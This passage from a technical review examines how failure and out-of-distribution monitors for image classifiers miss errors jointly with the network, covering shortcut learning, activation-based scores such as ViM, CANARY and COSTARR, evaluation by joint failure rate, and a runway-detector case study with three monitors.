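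The networks' answers fit this account. They classified 94% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds, 81% of the empty land scenes as landbirds, and 87% of the bald men as having grey hair. No class fits an empty landscape, so whenever the monitor misses one, the network and the monitor fail together.

The shortcut comes from the training data, so most copies of the network retrained with new seeds should learn it too, and a monitor using another copy's activations would miss many of the same images. Knight and Leveson's programmers likewise shared mistaken assumptions, though they had never met.

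The monitor can still work when the network relies on a shortcut. For a waterbird photographed on land, the first two terms of the log-odds have opposite signs and partly cancel. This lowers the network's confidence, so the monitor may flag the image whether the answer is right or wrong. The monitor is most likely to miss an error when the image contains no evidence against the shortcut, as with an empty landscape, or when the shortcut is much stronger than the evidence from the bird.

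These conflicting images can also make the monitor worse at detecting empty landscapes. Suppose a tenth of the familiar images show birds on the wrong background, and these images score lowest. To accept 95% of familiar images, the designer has to set the threshold low enough to accept half of the conflicting ones. The monitor then also accepts any empty landscape that scores above that threshold.

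### Training the network to ignore the shortcut

If a shortcut causes both failures, removing it should reduce both. Ming and colleagues tried five training methods meant to make networks rely on features that hold across environments. None helped much, with the best reducing the energy score's miss rate from 74% to 71% on Waterbirds and from 71% to 69% on CelebA.

Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that these methods failed because of how Ming and colleagues set them up. Each environment contained only one kind of background, so learning to classify birds well on water did not restrict what the network did on land. One method concentrates on whichever group of images has the highest loss, but the groups were defined by background alone, so the relationship between background and bird stayed the same.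 Another removes information about the background from the activations, which also removes information about the bird if background and class are strongly correlated.

Their own method gives each training image the weight

P(y) / P(y | z),

where y is its class and z is its background. If the classes are equally common and r is 0.9, a waterbird on water has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, while a waterbird on land has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. In the weighted data, each background is equally likely to contain either kind of bird, so the background alone no longer helps to predict the class.

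On Waterbirds with r = 0.7, reweighting raised the energy score's AUROC from 82.1% to 86.9%, compared with 82.9% for the best of the five methods Ming and colleagues tried. Reweighting also improved softmax confidence on the coloured digits and CelebA, and did not make either kind of score worse at detecting images with new backgrounds.

For distance scores, Zhang and Ranganath add a penalty, calculated on the weighted data, for any information about the background that the activations and class together carry. Combined with reweighting, the penalty generally improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance, except on the coloured digits and on CelebA at the strongest correlation, where results varied widely between runs. So discarding information can help a monitor if that information is irrelevant to the task and shared by familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Distance-preserving training, discussed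 in the previous section, would tend to keep such information.

Zhang and Ranganath's results also qualify the advantage that Ming and colleagues found for monitors that use activations. In some of Zhang and Ranganath's Waterbirds tests, the Mahalanobis distance did worse than output-based scores, even when the correlation was strong. They computed the distance from only the second-to-last layer, whereas Ming and colleagues combined all the layers, which requires some unfamiliar images for tuning.

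The main limitation of reweighting is that the designer has to know the shortcut in advance. Exact labels may not be necessary, since using the outer border of each image as a stand-in for the background worked about as well on Waterbirds, but the designer still has to suspect that the background is the shortcut.

### Larger pretrained networks

Networks pretrained on large image collections might be less affected, since they learn features for many things besides the classes of one small dataset. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* by fitting monitors to the activations of unmodified pretrained feature extractors.

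They also introduce a score called SPROD, which does not need to know the shortcut. It averages the activations of each class, then finds the training images that lie closer to another class's average. These images probably share that class's shortcut, so SPROD gives them a separate average. After regrouping the images once more, it scores a new input by its distance to the nearest average. The miss rates below are for ResNet-50, with 5% of familiar images flagged:

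| Unfamiliar inputs | Softmax confidence | Nearest neighbour | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird backgrounds without birds | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| Street and country scenes without cars | 97% | 43% | 19% |
| Objects that often accompany a class, such as bird feeders | 74% | 70% | 58% |
| New animals in familiar surroundings | 84% | 80% | 70% |
| Bald men, for a network that recognises blond hair | 99% | 94% | 94% |

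The result for bird backgrounds is far better than those of Ming and colleagues, who had trained their networks further on the biased bird data. Zohrabi and colleagues found that such training generally makes detection worse, especially for scores computed from activations. Softmax confidence still missed 88%, probably because the output layer has to learn from the biased data even if the earlier layers do not.

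The other rows show that pretraining does not solve the problem. Flagging 5% of all images at random would miss 95% of the bald men, so the best score was barely better than chance. The difficulty comes from the familiar surroundings or attributes. When Zohrabi and colleagues used house numbers and unrelated scenes as the unfamiliar inputs, the nearest-neighbour score missed only 0.1% of them on average.

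Newer networks helped somewhat. Averaged over the five datasets, the AUROC of softmax confidence rose from 62% with ResNet-50 to 72% with the newer ConvNeXt. The AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score rose from 80% to 86% with the same change of network, but stayed at 80% with a small version of DINOv2.

CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, can classify birds from the class names without training on the biased dataset. MCM, a monitor that uses CLIP this way, missed about 6% of the empty bird backgrounds in the results that Zohrabi and colleagues quote. Two other papers they cite report 14% and 26% for the same method, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

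CLIP also uses shortcuts. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tests 18 versions of CLIP and describes associations between objects and backgrounds, such as sharks and water, as a dominant source of misleading correlations. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP resists shortcuts better than linear classifiers do, and that larger versions are better at separating real members of a class from images that contain only the shortcut. However, CLIP does much worse than linear classifiers on class names with two meanings, such as "crane", and on images that contain writing.

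Larger models that answer questions about images have the problem too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests how much shortcuts in real photographs mislead them. Further training on artificial examples helped the models handle shortcuts they had not been trained on, but lowered their overall performance.

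## What the activations contain that the output does not

An unfamiliar image can produce activations in the earlier layers unlike those of any training image and still get a confident answer, because the final layer responds to only some of the differences. A monitor can use the remaining differences to detect the image, which is the strongest argument for internal monitors. This does not work in a collision, where the activations match those of a familiar image. The extra information helps a lot in detecting objects outside the network's classes, but much less in detecting ordinary wrong answers.

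### Where the information drops out

The step from activations to logits can by itself discard a lot of information. The image classifier BiT has 2,048 activations in its second-to-last layer but only 1,000 classes. At least 1,048 independent directions therefore have no effect on any logit, and the activations can change by any amount along them without changing the answer or the confidence.

ViT-B/16 has 768 activations for the same 1,000 classes, so its logits can preserve all the information in them. The loss comes when softmax confidence reduces the logits to one number. Shin and Kim derive the 767 blind directions mentioned in the opening section from the chain rule:

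∇confidence = Wᵀ × (rate of change of confidence with each logit),

where W holds the final layer's weights and ∇confidence is the rate of change with each activation. For any one input, the result is a list of 768 numbers, which defines the single direction that confidence responds to. This holds only locally, because the direction differs from input to input and a large shift can change confidence where a small one would not.

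Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, built a well-known score that uses the lost information. They find the main directions in which the activations of training images vary, 1,000 of them for BiT, and measure the length of whatever lies outside those directions. This remainder is called the residual. Their score is equivalent to

α × ‖residual‖ − log Σ exp(ℓₖ),

where ℓₖ is the logit for class k and the second term is the energy score from the previous section. The constant α puts the residual on the same scale as the logits. A high value marks the input as unfamiliar.

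These are the AUROCs for telling four sets of unfamiliar images from BiT's familiar ones:

| Score | Textures | Plants | Varied photographs | Images chosen to fool detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 79.8% | 87.9% | 84.2% | 57.1% |
| Residual alone | 97.7% | 76.8% | 80.6% | 81.6% |
| ViM | 98.9% | 89.3% | 91.5% | 83.9% |

The residual distinguishes the texture images from familiar ones almost perfectly, but it does worse than confidence on the plant images, which have the smallest residuals of the four sets. None of the network's classes fits the unfamiliar images, so every miss is a failure of both the network and its monitor. With thresholds that accept 95% of familiar images, softmax confidence missed 78% of the unfamiliar ones on average, and ViM missed 41%.

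With ViT-B/16, which was trained on a larger image collection, the miss rates were 42% and 18%. The energy score, which uses only the logits, missed 22%, so most of that improvement did not require the activations.

### Why the same scores are poor at finding errors

Shin and Kim tested how well such scores separate right answers from wrong ones when the images show familiar classes in altered or unusual forms. With ViT-B/16, the average AUROC was 85.4% for softmax confidence, 70.7% for ViM, 49.4% for the nearest-neighbour score and 42.3% for the Mahalanobis distance. The last two are worse than guessing, which would give 50%.

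Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain why softmax confidence is hard to beat at detecting wrong answers. Training fits the softmax probabilities to the chance of each class given the input, so they should be the best guide to whether an answer is right. A score based on something else may detect unfamiliar images better but separate right answers from wrong ones less well. In one of their tests with ResNet-50, the energy score beat softmax confidence at detecting unfamiliar images mainly because it ranked wrong answers on familiar images closer to right ones. That change improves results on a benchmark for unfamiliar inputs, where right and wrong answers on familiar images count the same, but it makes an error monitor worse.

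Their remedy, SIRC, lets a second score matter only when it is clearly abnormal. If S₁ is softmax confidence and S₂ is a score that falls for unfamiliar inputs, the combined score is

−(1 − S₁) × (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a))).

They set a to three standard deviations below the average of S₂ on familiar images, and b to 1 divided by that standard deviation. When S₂ is average, the last factor is 1.05 and barely affects the ranking. When S₂ is five standard deviations below average, the factor is 8.4, so an answer with 99% confidence ranks about the same as an answer with 92% confidence and an average S₂.

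*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025), a broader benchmark, supports using different scores to detect errors and unfamiliar inputs. Simple scores based on output probabilities were best at finding errors, with both convolutional networks and vision transformers. For detecting unfamiliar inputs with fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading scores mostly measured residuals or how badly a simplified copy of the activations matched the original.

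There are exceptions. In Shin and Kim's own results for one network, the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 79.3% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, slightly above the 78.7% for softmax confidence.

### Testing what distance adds to confidence

A monitor that finds errors well on its own may still add nothing, if it flags the answers about which the network is already unsure. Shin and Kim therefore measured how much different distance scores improve on softmax confidence when the two are combined. Their method, CANARY, works as follows:

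1. Run the training images through the finished network and keep the activations of those it classifies correctly.
2. Find the 512 directions in which these activations vary most, and remove them. On ViT-B/16 this leaves a residual with 256 dimensions.
3. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest residual among correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
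4. Compare this distance with those of correctly classified validation images. The typicality s_r is the share of them with a larger distance.
5. Convert softmax confidence to a percentile in the same way, giving s_m.
6. Compute the combined score, w × ln(s_m) + (1 − w) × ln(s_r).

The weight w determines how much an unusual residual can override confidence. Suppose an answer's confidence is at the 60th percentile, but only 1% of correct answers have a larger distance. The answer then ranks like one with an average distance and confidence at the 49th percentile if w is 0.95, or at the 11th percentile if w is 0.70.

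Shin and Kim chose w using ordinary validation images, including the network's errors on them, and then kept it fixed. They therefore tuned CANARY without examples of the altered images in the main tests. They tested each of five networks under 77 conditions: 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths each, plus a set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers and a set of drawings and other renditions.

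Shin and Kim varied the parts of this design separately. When they used the distance alone on ViT-B/16, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all classes raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the distance with confidence, the same change raised it by only about 0.2 points on every network. They call this "conditional redundancy". Softmax confidence already largely measures how closely an image resembles its predicted class, so a monitor that measures this again mostly repeats the network's own judgement.

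The small remaining benefit matters more on difficult images. On the photographs chosen to fool classifiers, comparing with the predicted class still improved on confidence for every network. Comparing with all classes helped less, and for ViT-B/16 it made the combined score worse than confidence alone.

### How large the gains are

CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of the 385 test conditions. This count uses a measure based on the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds and adjusted for the network's accuracy. By AUROC the count was 379, and the largest loss was 0.02 percentage points. The gains were usually small too:

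| Network | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, CANARY | Gain in points | Weight on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.37% | 85.45% | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-50 | 83.89% | 84.01% | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.31% | 85.76% | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Swin-B | 82.98% | 83.77% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.18% | 84.06% | 0.88 | 0.70 |

The count of 382 shows that the combination is safe to use, but gives little indication of how many errors it catches. Shin and Kim also report a measure that Traub and colleagues recommend, the probability that an input is accepted and the network's answer is wrong, averaged over all acceptance rates. This average fell from 155.3 to 153.3 failures per 1,000 inputs for EfficientNet-B4, and from 98.2 to 98.0 for ViT-B/16. The largest AUROC gain for any one network and image set was 2.8 points, for EfficientNet-B4 on drawings and other renditions.

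The gains tended to be larger for networks whose confidence predicted their errors less well. Shin and Kim tested this on two versions of ViT-B/16 that had the same architecture and initial training but different fine-tuning. On ordinary images, one version's confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than the other's. That version gained 0.42 points under changed conditions, while the other gained 0.08. The activations seem to add most when the final layer uses them poorly, though fine-tuning changes the activations as well as the final layer.

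Shin and Kim write that a score avoids redundancy only if the main directions of variation are removed. Their later tests suggest that removing them matters less than that claim implies. Although the main directions add almost nothing to confidence, keeping them does very little harm. On Swin-B, removing anywhere from none to 512 of the 1,024 directions changed the combined AUROC by less than 0.1 points.

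How the residual is measured matters more. When SIRC used the residual's overall length as its second score, it matched or beat confidence in only 289 of the 385 conditions, and its worst loss was 3.9 points of AUROC. Length alone does not show whether a residual is normal for the predicted class. *ShiftGuard* (2026) also combines softmax confidence with a feature distance, but its experiment was smaller, with a single training run on CIFAR-10.

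As with a near-collision, CANARY cannot catch an error if the image produces activations typical of the wrong class.

### Features that small weights suppress

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) looks in individual features for information that the output loses. Many of the weights that produce a class's logit are close to zero, because the features they multiply are useful only for other classes. An unfamiliar object can activate those features strongly without changing the logit much.

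For example, suppose a class has the weights 2, 1 and 0.01. A familiar image with activations 3, 2 and 0.5 has a logit of 8.005, and an unfamiliar one with activations 3, 2 and 8 has a logit of 8.08. The logits are almost equal, although the third activation is 16 times as large in the unfamiliar image. The cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations is 0.53, where 1 would mean they point the same way. Multiplying each activation by its weight raises the cosine to almost exactly 1.

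COSTARR joins the list of activations to the list of weighted activations for the predicted class. It computes the cosine similarity between this combined list and its average over correctly classified training images of that class. It then rescales the similarity to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the highest logit, also rescaled. An input therefore gets a high score only if it has both a high logit and activations typical of that class.

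Rabinowitz and colleagues tested five networks on NINCO, a set of photographs selected to exclude the networks' classes. COSTARR distinguished these from familiar images with an AUROC 4.4 to 7.2 points higher than softmax confidence did. The gain was largest for the vision transformer Hiera-H, from 83.5% to 90.7%. PostMax, an earlier method that divides the highest logit by the magnitude of the activation vector, scored 1.1 to 9.4 points lower than COSTARR.

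These AUROCs measure the detection of unknown classes, so they do not show how well COSTARR finds wrong answers on familiar ones. The method builds its averages without any unfamiliar images, but Rabinowitz and colleagues used 10,000 of them from another collection to set the alarm threshold in their main test. At that threshold, ResNet-50 with COSTARR handled 69.3% of the mixture of familiar and NINCO images correctly, compared with 67.5% for softmax confidence. When they set the threshold using a different collection of unfamiliar images, COSTARR's figure fell to 62.7%. A good threshold therefore seems to depend on examples of the failures the method will face, although the ranking may not need them.

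Small weights also explain only part of the improvement. On Hiera-H, Rabinowitz and colleagues tested versions of the method that used only the original activations or only the weighted ones. They used a measure that combines correct classification with the rejection of unknown images. On NINCO, the original activations alone scored 80.9% and the weighted ones 80.7%, compared with 81.2% for the full method and 76.0% for softmax confidence. Since the weighted activations alone did nearly as well as the full method, this network seems to lose more information by adding them into a single logit than by suppressing individual features with small weights. On ResNet-50, however, the weighted activations alone scored only 36.5%, while the original ones scored 68.1%.

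### Following activations across layers

The methods above read only the second-to-last layer. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, published in July 2026, uses activations from five points in a ResNet-50 that classifies CIFAR-10 images. At each point, the monitor summarises the activations in 112 numbers. Some measure how rapidly the activations vary across the image or how they vary at different scales, and others are basic statistics such as their average and spread. A small recurrent network reads the five summaries in both directions and estimates the probability that the classifier's answer is wrong.

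This monitor learned from examples of failures, starting with the classifier's ordinary errors on validation images. Later stages added rotated, shifted and noisy images, then images altered to fool the classifier. The reported test again uses ordinary errors on validation images, and the paper describes no separate test set. The results may therefore be partly due to the monitor memorizing particular images, and they do not show how it would handle a new kind of failure.

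Three training runs gave AUROCs of 90.9%, 50.0% (no better than guessing) and 96.2%. The average, 79.0%, is far above the 50.5% reported for softmax confidence, but that baseline is implausibly low. Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax baseline reached 93% on the same task on CIFAR-10, and *RAT* (2025) lists 91.6% for an existing method. The comparison is poor evidence that the layers contain much more information about errors than the output does.

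The proposed explanation is also weak. The paper argues that errors disturb how activations change from layer to layer, and it measures that change by comparing the activations' frequencies. This measure averaged 6.99 for wrong answers and 6.86 for right ones, with a standard deviation of about 1 in each group. If both groups were normally distributed, the measure alone would give an AUROC of only about 54%. Removing the frequency features from the monitor raised its AUROC from 90.9% to 95.8%, though the two versions were trained for different lengths of time.

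*Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (2026) applies a similar idea to a network that outlines cancers in medical scans. A classifier takes sparse-autoencoder features from several layers as input and learns which combinations accompany failures. Unlike a plain distance measure, such a monitor can pick out the differences related to errors and ignore the rest, but it can learn to do this only from failures that someone has already collected.

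Methods that don't train on failures give mixed results when they use more layers. Wang and colleagues found that adding earlier layers to the Mahalanobis distance lowered BiT's average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images from 87%, using the second-to-last layer alone, to 56%. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) gives every layer equal weight and beats the Mahalanobis distance by 3.4 points on ResNet-50, but trails another method by 3.5 points on RegNet.

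*Mysteries of the Deep* offers a reason for such differences. It applies the network's own output step to several layers and averages the confidences. With one version of CLIP, this reduced the average miss rate for unfamiliar images from 46% to 29%. The method made little difference with vision transformers trained on labelled images, because their earlier layers gave nearly equal probability to every class. Earlier layers can hold information that this kind of averaging does not extract.

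### How much of the signal is new

The methods differ in how much of the gap between softmax confidence's AUROC and a perfect 100% they close. For finding wrong answers under changed conditions, CANARY closed 0.5% to 5% of the gap, depending on the network. For detecting unfamiliar objects, COSTARR closed 21% to 44% on NINCO, and ViM closed 60% with BiT and 64% with ViT-B/16.

However, softmax confidence is a weak baseline for detecting unfamiliar objects, because other scores make better use of the output. A fairer estimate of what the activations added starts from the best score in Wang and colleagues' comparison that used only logits or probabilities. From that baseline, ViM closed 44% of the gap when the network was BiT and 26% when it was ViT-B/16.

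Training adjusts the final layer to use whatever information distinguishes the familiar classes, so the output already reflects most of it. The layer isn't trained to use signs that an object is unfamiliar, because it has never had to classify such objects. An internal monitor therefore adds little to the network's own confidence when the network confuses one familiar class with another, but it can add a substantial amount of information when the object belongs to none of the classes.

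The 0.5% to 5% figure is a lower limit on how much information about errors the activations contain, because CANARY uses only one layer and one kind of distance. Part of the remaining gap may be impossible to close with any layer, because some images are too ambiguous for anyone to predict whether the network's answer will be right.

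## Tests that count joint failures of network and monitor

Counting joint failures requires recording, for every input, whether the network was wrong and whether the monitor flagged the input. Most published comparisons of monitors record only whether the monitor flagged the input, and check that against which dataset the input came from. A few experiments record both. One from 2026 studied a network that finds runways in images taken from a landing aircraft. Its results are detailed enough to calculate how often an internal monitor and two external ones miss the network's errors.

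### What a standard benchmark leaves out

A standard benchmark mixes test images from the dataset the network was trained on with images from another dataset, and credits a monitor for accepting the first kind and flagging the second. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) calls this scoring by an "outlier label" and distinguishes it from scoring by a "failure label", which records whether the network's answer was wrong. Under the outlier label, a monitor gets credit for accepting a familiar image even when the network misclassifies it, which is a joint failure.

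The outlier label can also be wrong. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" set included a class the network had been trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

Guérin and colleagues measured how much safety a perfect score on such a benchmark would provide. They paired each of three familiar datasets with nine unfamiliar ones and tested two networks on every pair, for 54 test conditions. The unfamiliar sets contained new classes, altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated) or images changed deliberately to fool the network. Because they knew which dataset each image came from, they could simulate a perfect unfamiliarity monitor. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the easiest case, this monitor caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median condition. It did worse on the other two kinds of images,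 where it also rejected many of the network's correct answers.

The missing 7% are errors on familiar images. If a network gets 10 of 100 familiar images wrong and is also given 100 images of new classes, it makes 110 errors, and a perfect unfamiliarity monitor accepts the 10 on familiar images. With fewer new images in the mixture, the monitor would catch a smaller share of the errors.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the two kinds of scoring ranked them differently. Outside-the-Box, which records the range of activations seen in training and flags anything beyond it, caught the largest share of errors. Its results on unfamiliar images did not show this advantage.

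Their experiments also identified an avoidable cause of joint failures. Designers usually fit an internal monitor to all the training images, including the few that the trained network misclassifies, so the monitor treats the activations behind those errors as normal. Leaving out these images raised the share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77% on average, while the share of its alarms that were justified stayed at 68%.

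An earlier test had worse results. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021), Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues ran three monitors on 79 datasets and concluded that they were no more accurate than random alarms. One monitor used the network's input, one its activations and one its output. When the images were familiar, adding any of the three made the whole system less accurate than the network alone. The network was small and of an old design, and the researchers set up the monitors without any unfamiliar images, which is realistic but lowered the monitors' scores.

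Unfamiliarity still has some use as a proxy. *MOOD* (2026) tests monitors on networks that predict the properties of materials as numbers, so errors can be small or large. The monitors' AUROC for detecting unfamiliar materials was generally higher in the settings where the network's average error grew most. This suggests that the monitors can warn that a whole batch of inputs is risky, but not that they can identify which predictions in the batch are wrong.

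### How monitors compare when errors count

Jaeger and colleagues compared monitors by the failure label on six image collections, including medical slides and photographs from wildlife cameras. Their measure was the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds. No method they tested beat softmax confidence across the whole range of conditions. (One of the softmax baselines averaged the outputs of 50 runs with parts of the network switched off at random.)

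These are the results for plain softmax confidence and the Mahalanobis distance with a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100:

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New kinds of object within known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
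| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The distance score did better only on two of the three sets of new classes, the kind of input that standard benchmarks use.

Rounding may explain some earlier results in which other methods beat softmax confidence. When a network is very confident, its highest class probability is so close to 1 that the usual 32-bit precision rounds it to exactly 1, so answers with different confidence get the same score. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of the images. Calculating the probabilities at 64-bit precision raised the AUROC for finding errors from 85.9% to 94.9%, with no change to the network or the monitor.

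Traub and colleagues later reran this benchmark because they found a flaw in the averaged error rate. It gives great weight to a handful of errors made with very high confidence, and on CIFAR-10 many of those images were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. In one comparison it favoured a method that was worse both at classifying and at ranking its answers. Their replacement is the average joint failure rate used in the previous section. If a is the network's accuracy and A is the AUROC for separating its right answers from its wrong ones, the average is

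(1 − A) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2.

With an accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 85%, this average is 4.4%. Raising the AUROC to 90% lowers it to 3.6%, and a perfect monitor would lower it to 2%. Raising the accuracy to 90% while keeping the AUROC at 85% lowers it to 1.85%, so halving the network's errors helps slightly more than perfecting the monitor. Accuracy matters this much partly because the average includes thresholds at which the monitor accepts nearly everything.

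The new measure changed the three best methods on five of the six datasets, but it has not overturned the broader finding. The benchmark by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, described in the previous section, used both measures and still favoured simple scores for finding errors and other scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested using two scores with separate thresholds, one for unfamiliar inputs and one for doubtful answers. They used mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar images and counted every accepted wrong answer and every accepted unfamiliar image as a failure. On CIFAR-100, when the unfamiliar images were very different from the familiar ones, softmax confidence alone had an average error rate among accepted answers of 36.8%. Adding the best second score reduced it to 31.3%. When the unfamiliar images were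 similar to the familiar ones, the rate fell only from 20.2% to 19.6%.

Even these gains are optimistic, because the method uses the test labels to pick the best pair of thresholds. In one trial the researchers set the thresholds on validation images, then tested on handwritten digits. They scored the result with F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of familiar images that are both accepted and answered correctly. The pair scored 26.0, compared with 24.4 for confidence alone. Choosing both thresholds on the test images would have given 31.9.

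### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Averages over thresholds help researchers compare methods, but an engineer has to run a monitor at one threshold. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* defines three measures for that situation. In the simplest case, where an answer is either right or wrong and all errors are equally serious, each is a share of all inputs:

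- **Safety gain:** the network is wrong and the monitor raises an alarm.
- **Residual hazard:** the network is wrong and the monitor is silent.
- **Availability cost:** the network is right and the monitor raises an alarm.

Residual hazard is therefore the joint failure rate. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate, so two more useful figures follow by division:

coverage = safety gain / (safety gain + residual hazard)

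share of right answers flagged = availability cost / (1 − safety gain − residual hazard).

Equal figures mean that the monitor does no better than random flagging.

This happened in a small experiment in the same paper, although it is hard to see in the published figures. A network classified CIFAR-10 images, some with altered lighting. An internal monitor used the activations of the network's third layer. An external monitor applied the same method to the activations of an auto-encoder, a separate network that compresses images. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

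| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 23% | 23% |
| External | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 | 57% | 45% |

The internal monitor's availability cost was half that of the external one, but only because it raised fewer alarms. It flagged the classifier's wrong and right answers at the same rate. The external monitor did somewhat better than chance, even though it had no information about how the classifier processed an image. Both methods were deliberately simple, so the result is weak evidence about better monitors of either kind.

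In their general form, the measures compare what happens to the whole system with and without the monitor. In one example from the paper, a drone that has lost its position must choose a place to land. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when each candidate landing zone was judged separately. It removed only about a third of the hazard in the zones the drone would have ended up choosing, because rejecting a safe zone sometimes left only worse options. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same three measures to a monitor for cars.

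### A runway detector and three monitors

Dario and colleagues used the simple form of these measures to compare an internal monitor with two external ones on the same network. The network, a small version of the object detector YOLOv5, draws a box around the runway in an image taken during landing. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. Every test image contains exactly one runway.

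They counted a predicted box as correct only if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two covered together, so some of the errors are boxes in roughly the right place. They counted the whole image as wrong if the network missed the runway or drew any box that matched no runway.

The monitors work as follows:

1. **The flight-position check** is a fixed rule. It rejects an image if the aircraft is outside the range of positions and angles for which the system was designed, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles along the approach. In a real aircraft, the data would come from satellite positioning and motion sensors.
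2. **The image-statistics monitor** measures brightness, saturation, the number of edges, and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are). It rejects an image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images.
3. **The internal monitor** reads the logits behind each box that the network predicts. During training, it groups the logits of correct detections and records the range of values in each group. Logits outside these ranges trigger an alarm.

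The first two don't use the network at all and can reject an image before it runs. These are the results on the ordinary test images, with the last three columns calculated from the published shares:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
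| Flight position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The three monitors have about the same safety gain, but the calculated rates show that only the internal monitor clearly distinguished errors from right answers. It was more than twice as likely to flag an error as a right answer, and its phi is −0.15 (lower is better). Phi is −0.03 for the flight-position check and −0.01 or −0.02 for the image-statistics monitor, depending on rounding. The test had about 447 errors, so the small differences in how often these two monitors flagged errors and right answers could easily be due to chance.

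The flight-position check worked as intended, since it is supposed to enforce the design limits whether or not the network would have handled the image correctly. The network correctly handled about three-quarters of the images that the check rejected.

On these images, sharing the network's computation helped the monitor more than it hurt, but the benefit was small. The internal monitor still missed four in five errors, and 18% of the answers it accepted were wrong, compared with 20% of all answers without a monitor.

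### Whether the monitors miss the same errors

Two monitors that each catch a fifth of the errors could catch the same fifth or different ones. Dario and colleagues describe the combined gains as nearly matching the sum of the separate gains, which they take as evidence that the monitors complement each other. For all three monitors, the sum would be 0.127, and the observed gain was 0.097. That is closer to what would happen if the monitors were independent of each other among the network's errors. All three would then miss an error only if each missed it separately, so the share of errors caught would be

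1 − (1 − 0.228) × (1 − 0.203) × (1 − 0.198) = 0.506.

Multiplying by the error rate of 0.202 gives an expected safety gain of 0.102. The observed gain is slightly lower, so the monitors caught the same errors a little more often than they would if they were independent. Together they caught about 215 errors, compared with an expected 226. Each pair of monitors also fell slightly short of its expected gain.

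This independence is weak evidence that the monitors are worth combining, because random alarms would also be independent. On the ordinary images, the two external monitors' alarms were nearly independent of the network's errors as well as of each other, so they were close to random.

The false alarms accumulated in the same way. If the monitors raised them independently on images the network got right, the combined loss of availability would be 0.322, and the observed loss was 0.311. Adding both external monitors to the internal one raised the share of rejected images from 11% to 41%, but lowered the share of wrong answers among accepted images only from 18.1% to 17.7%. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too high for a safety-critical system.

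### When the images are corrupted

The comparison changed when Dario and colleagues corrupted the test images. They applied five kinds of corruption at three strengths each and retested the image-statistics and internal monitors. The flight-position check was irrelevant because the corruptions did not change the aircraft's recorded position. The table shows the strongest version of each corruption. All the monitors' rates are calculated from the published shares.

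| Corruption | Network wrong | Internal: errors flagged | Internal: right answers flagged | Image statistics: errors flagged | Image statistics: right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 61% | 34% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Defocus blur | 62% | 21% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Fog | 29% | 27% | 13% | 96% | 94% |
| Frosted blur | 41% | 20% | 18% | 70% | 73% |
| Gaussian noise | 82% | 6% | 46% | 100% | 100% |

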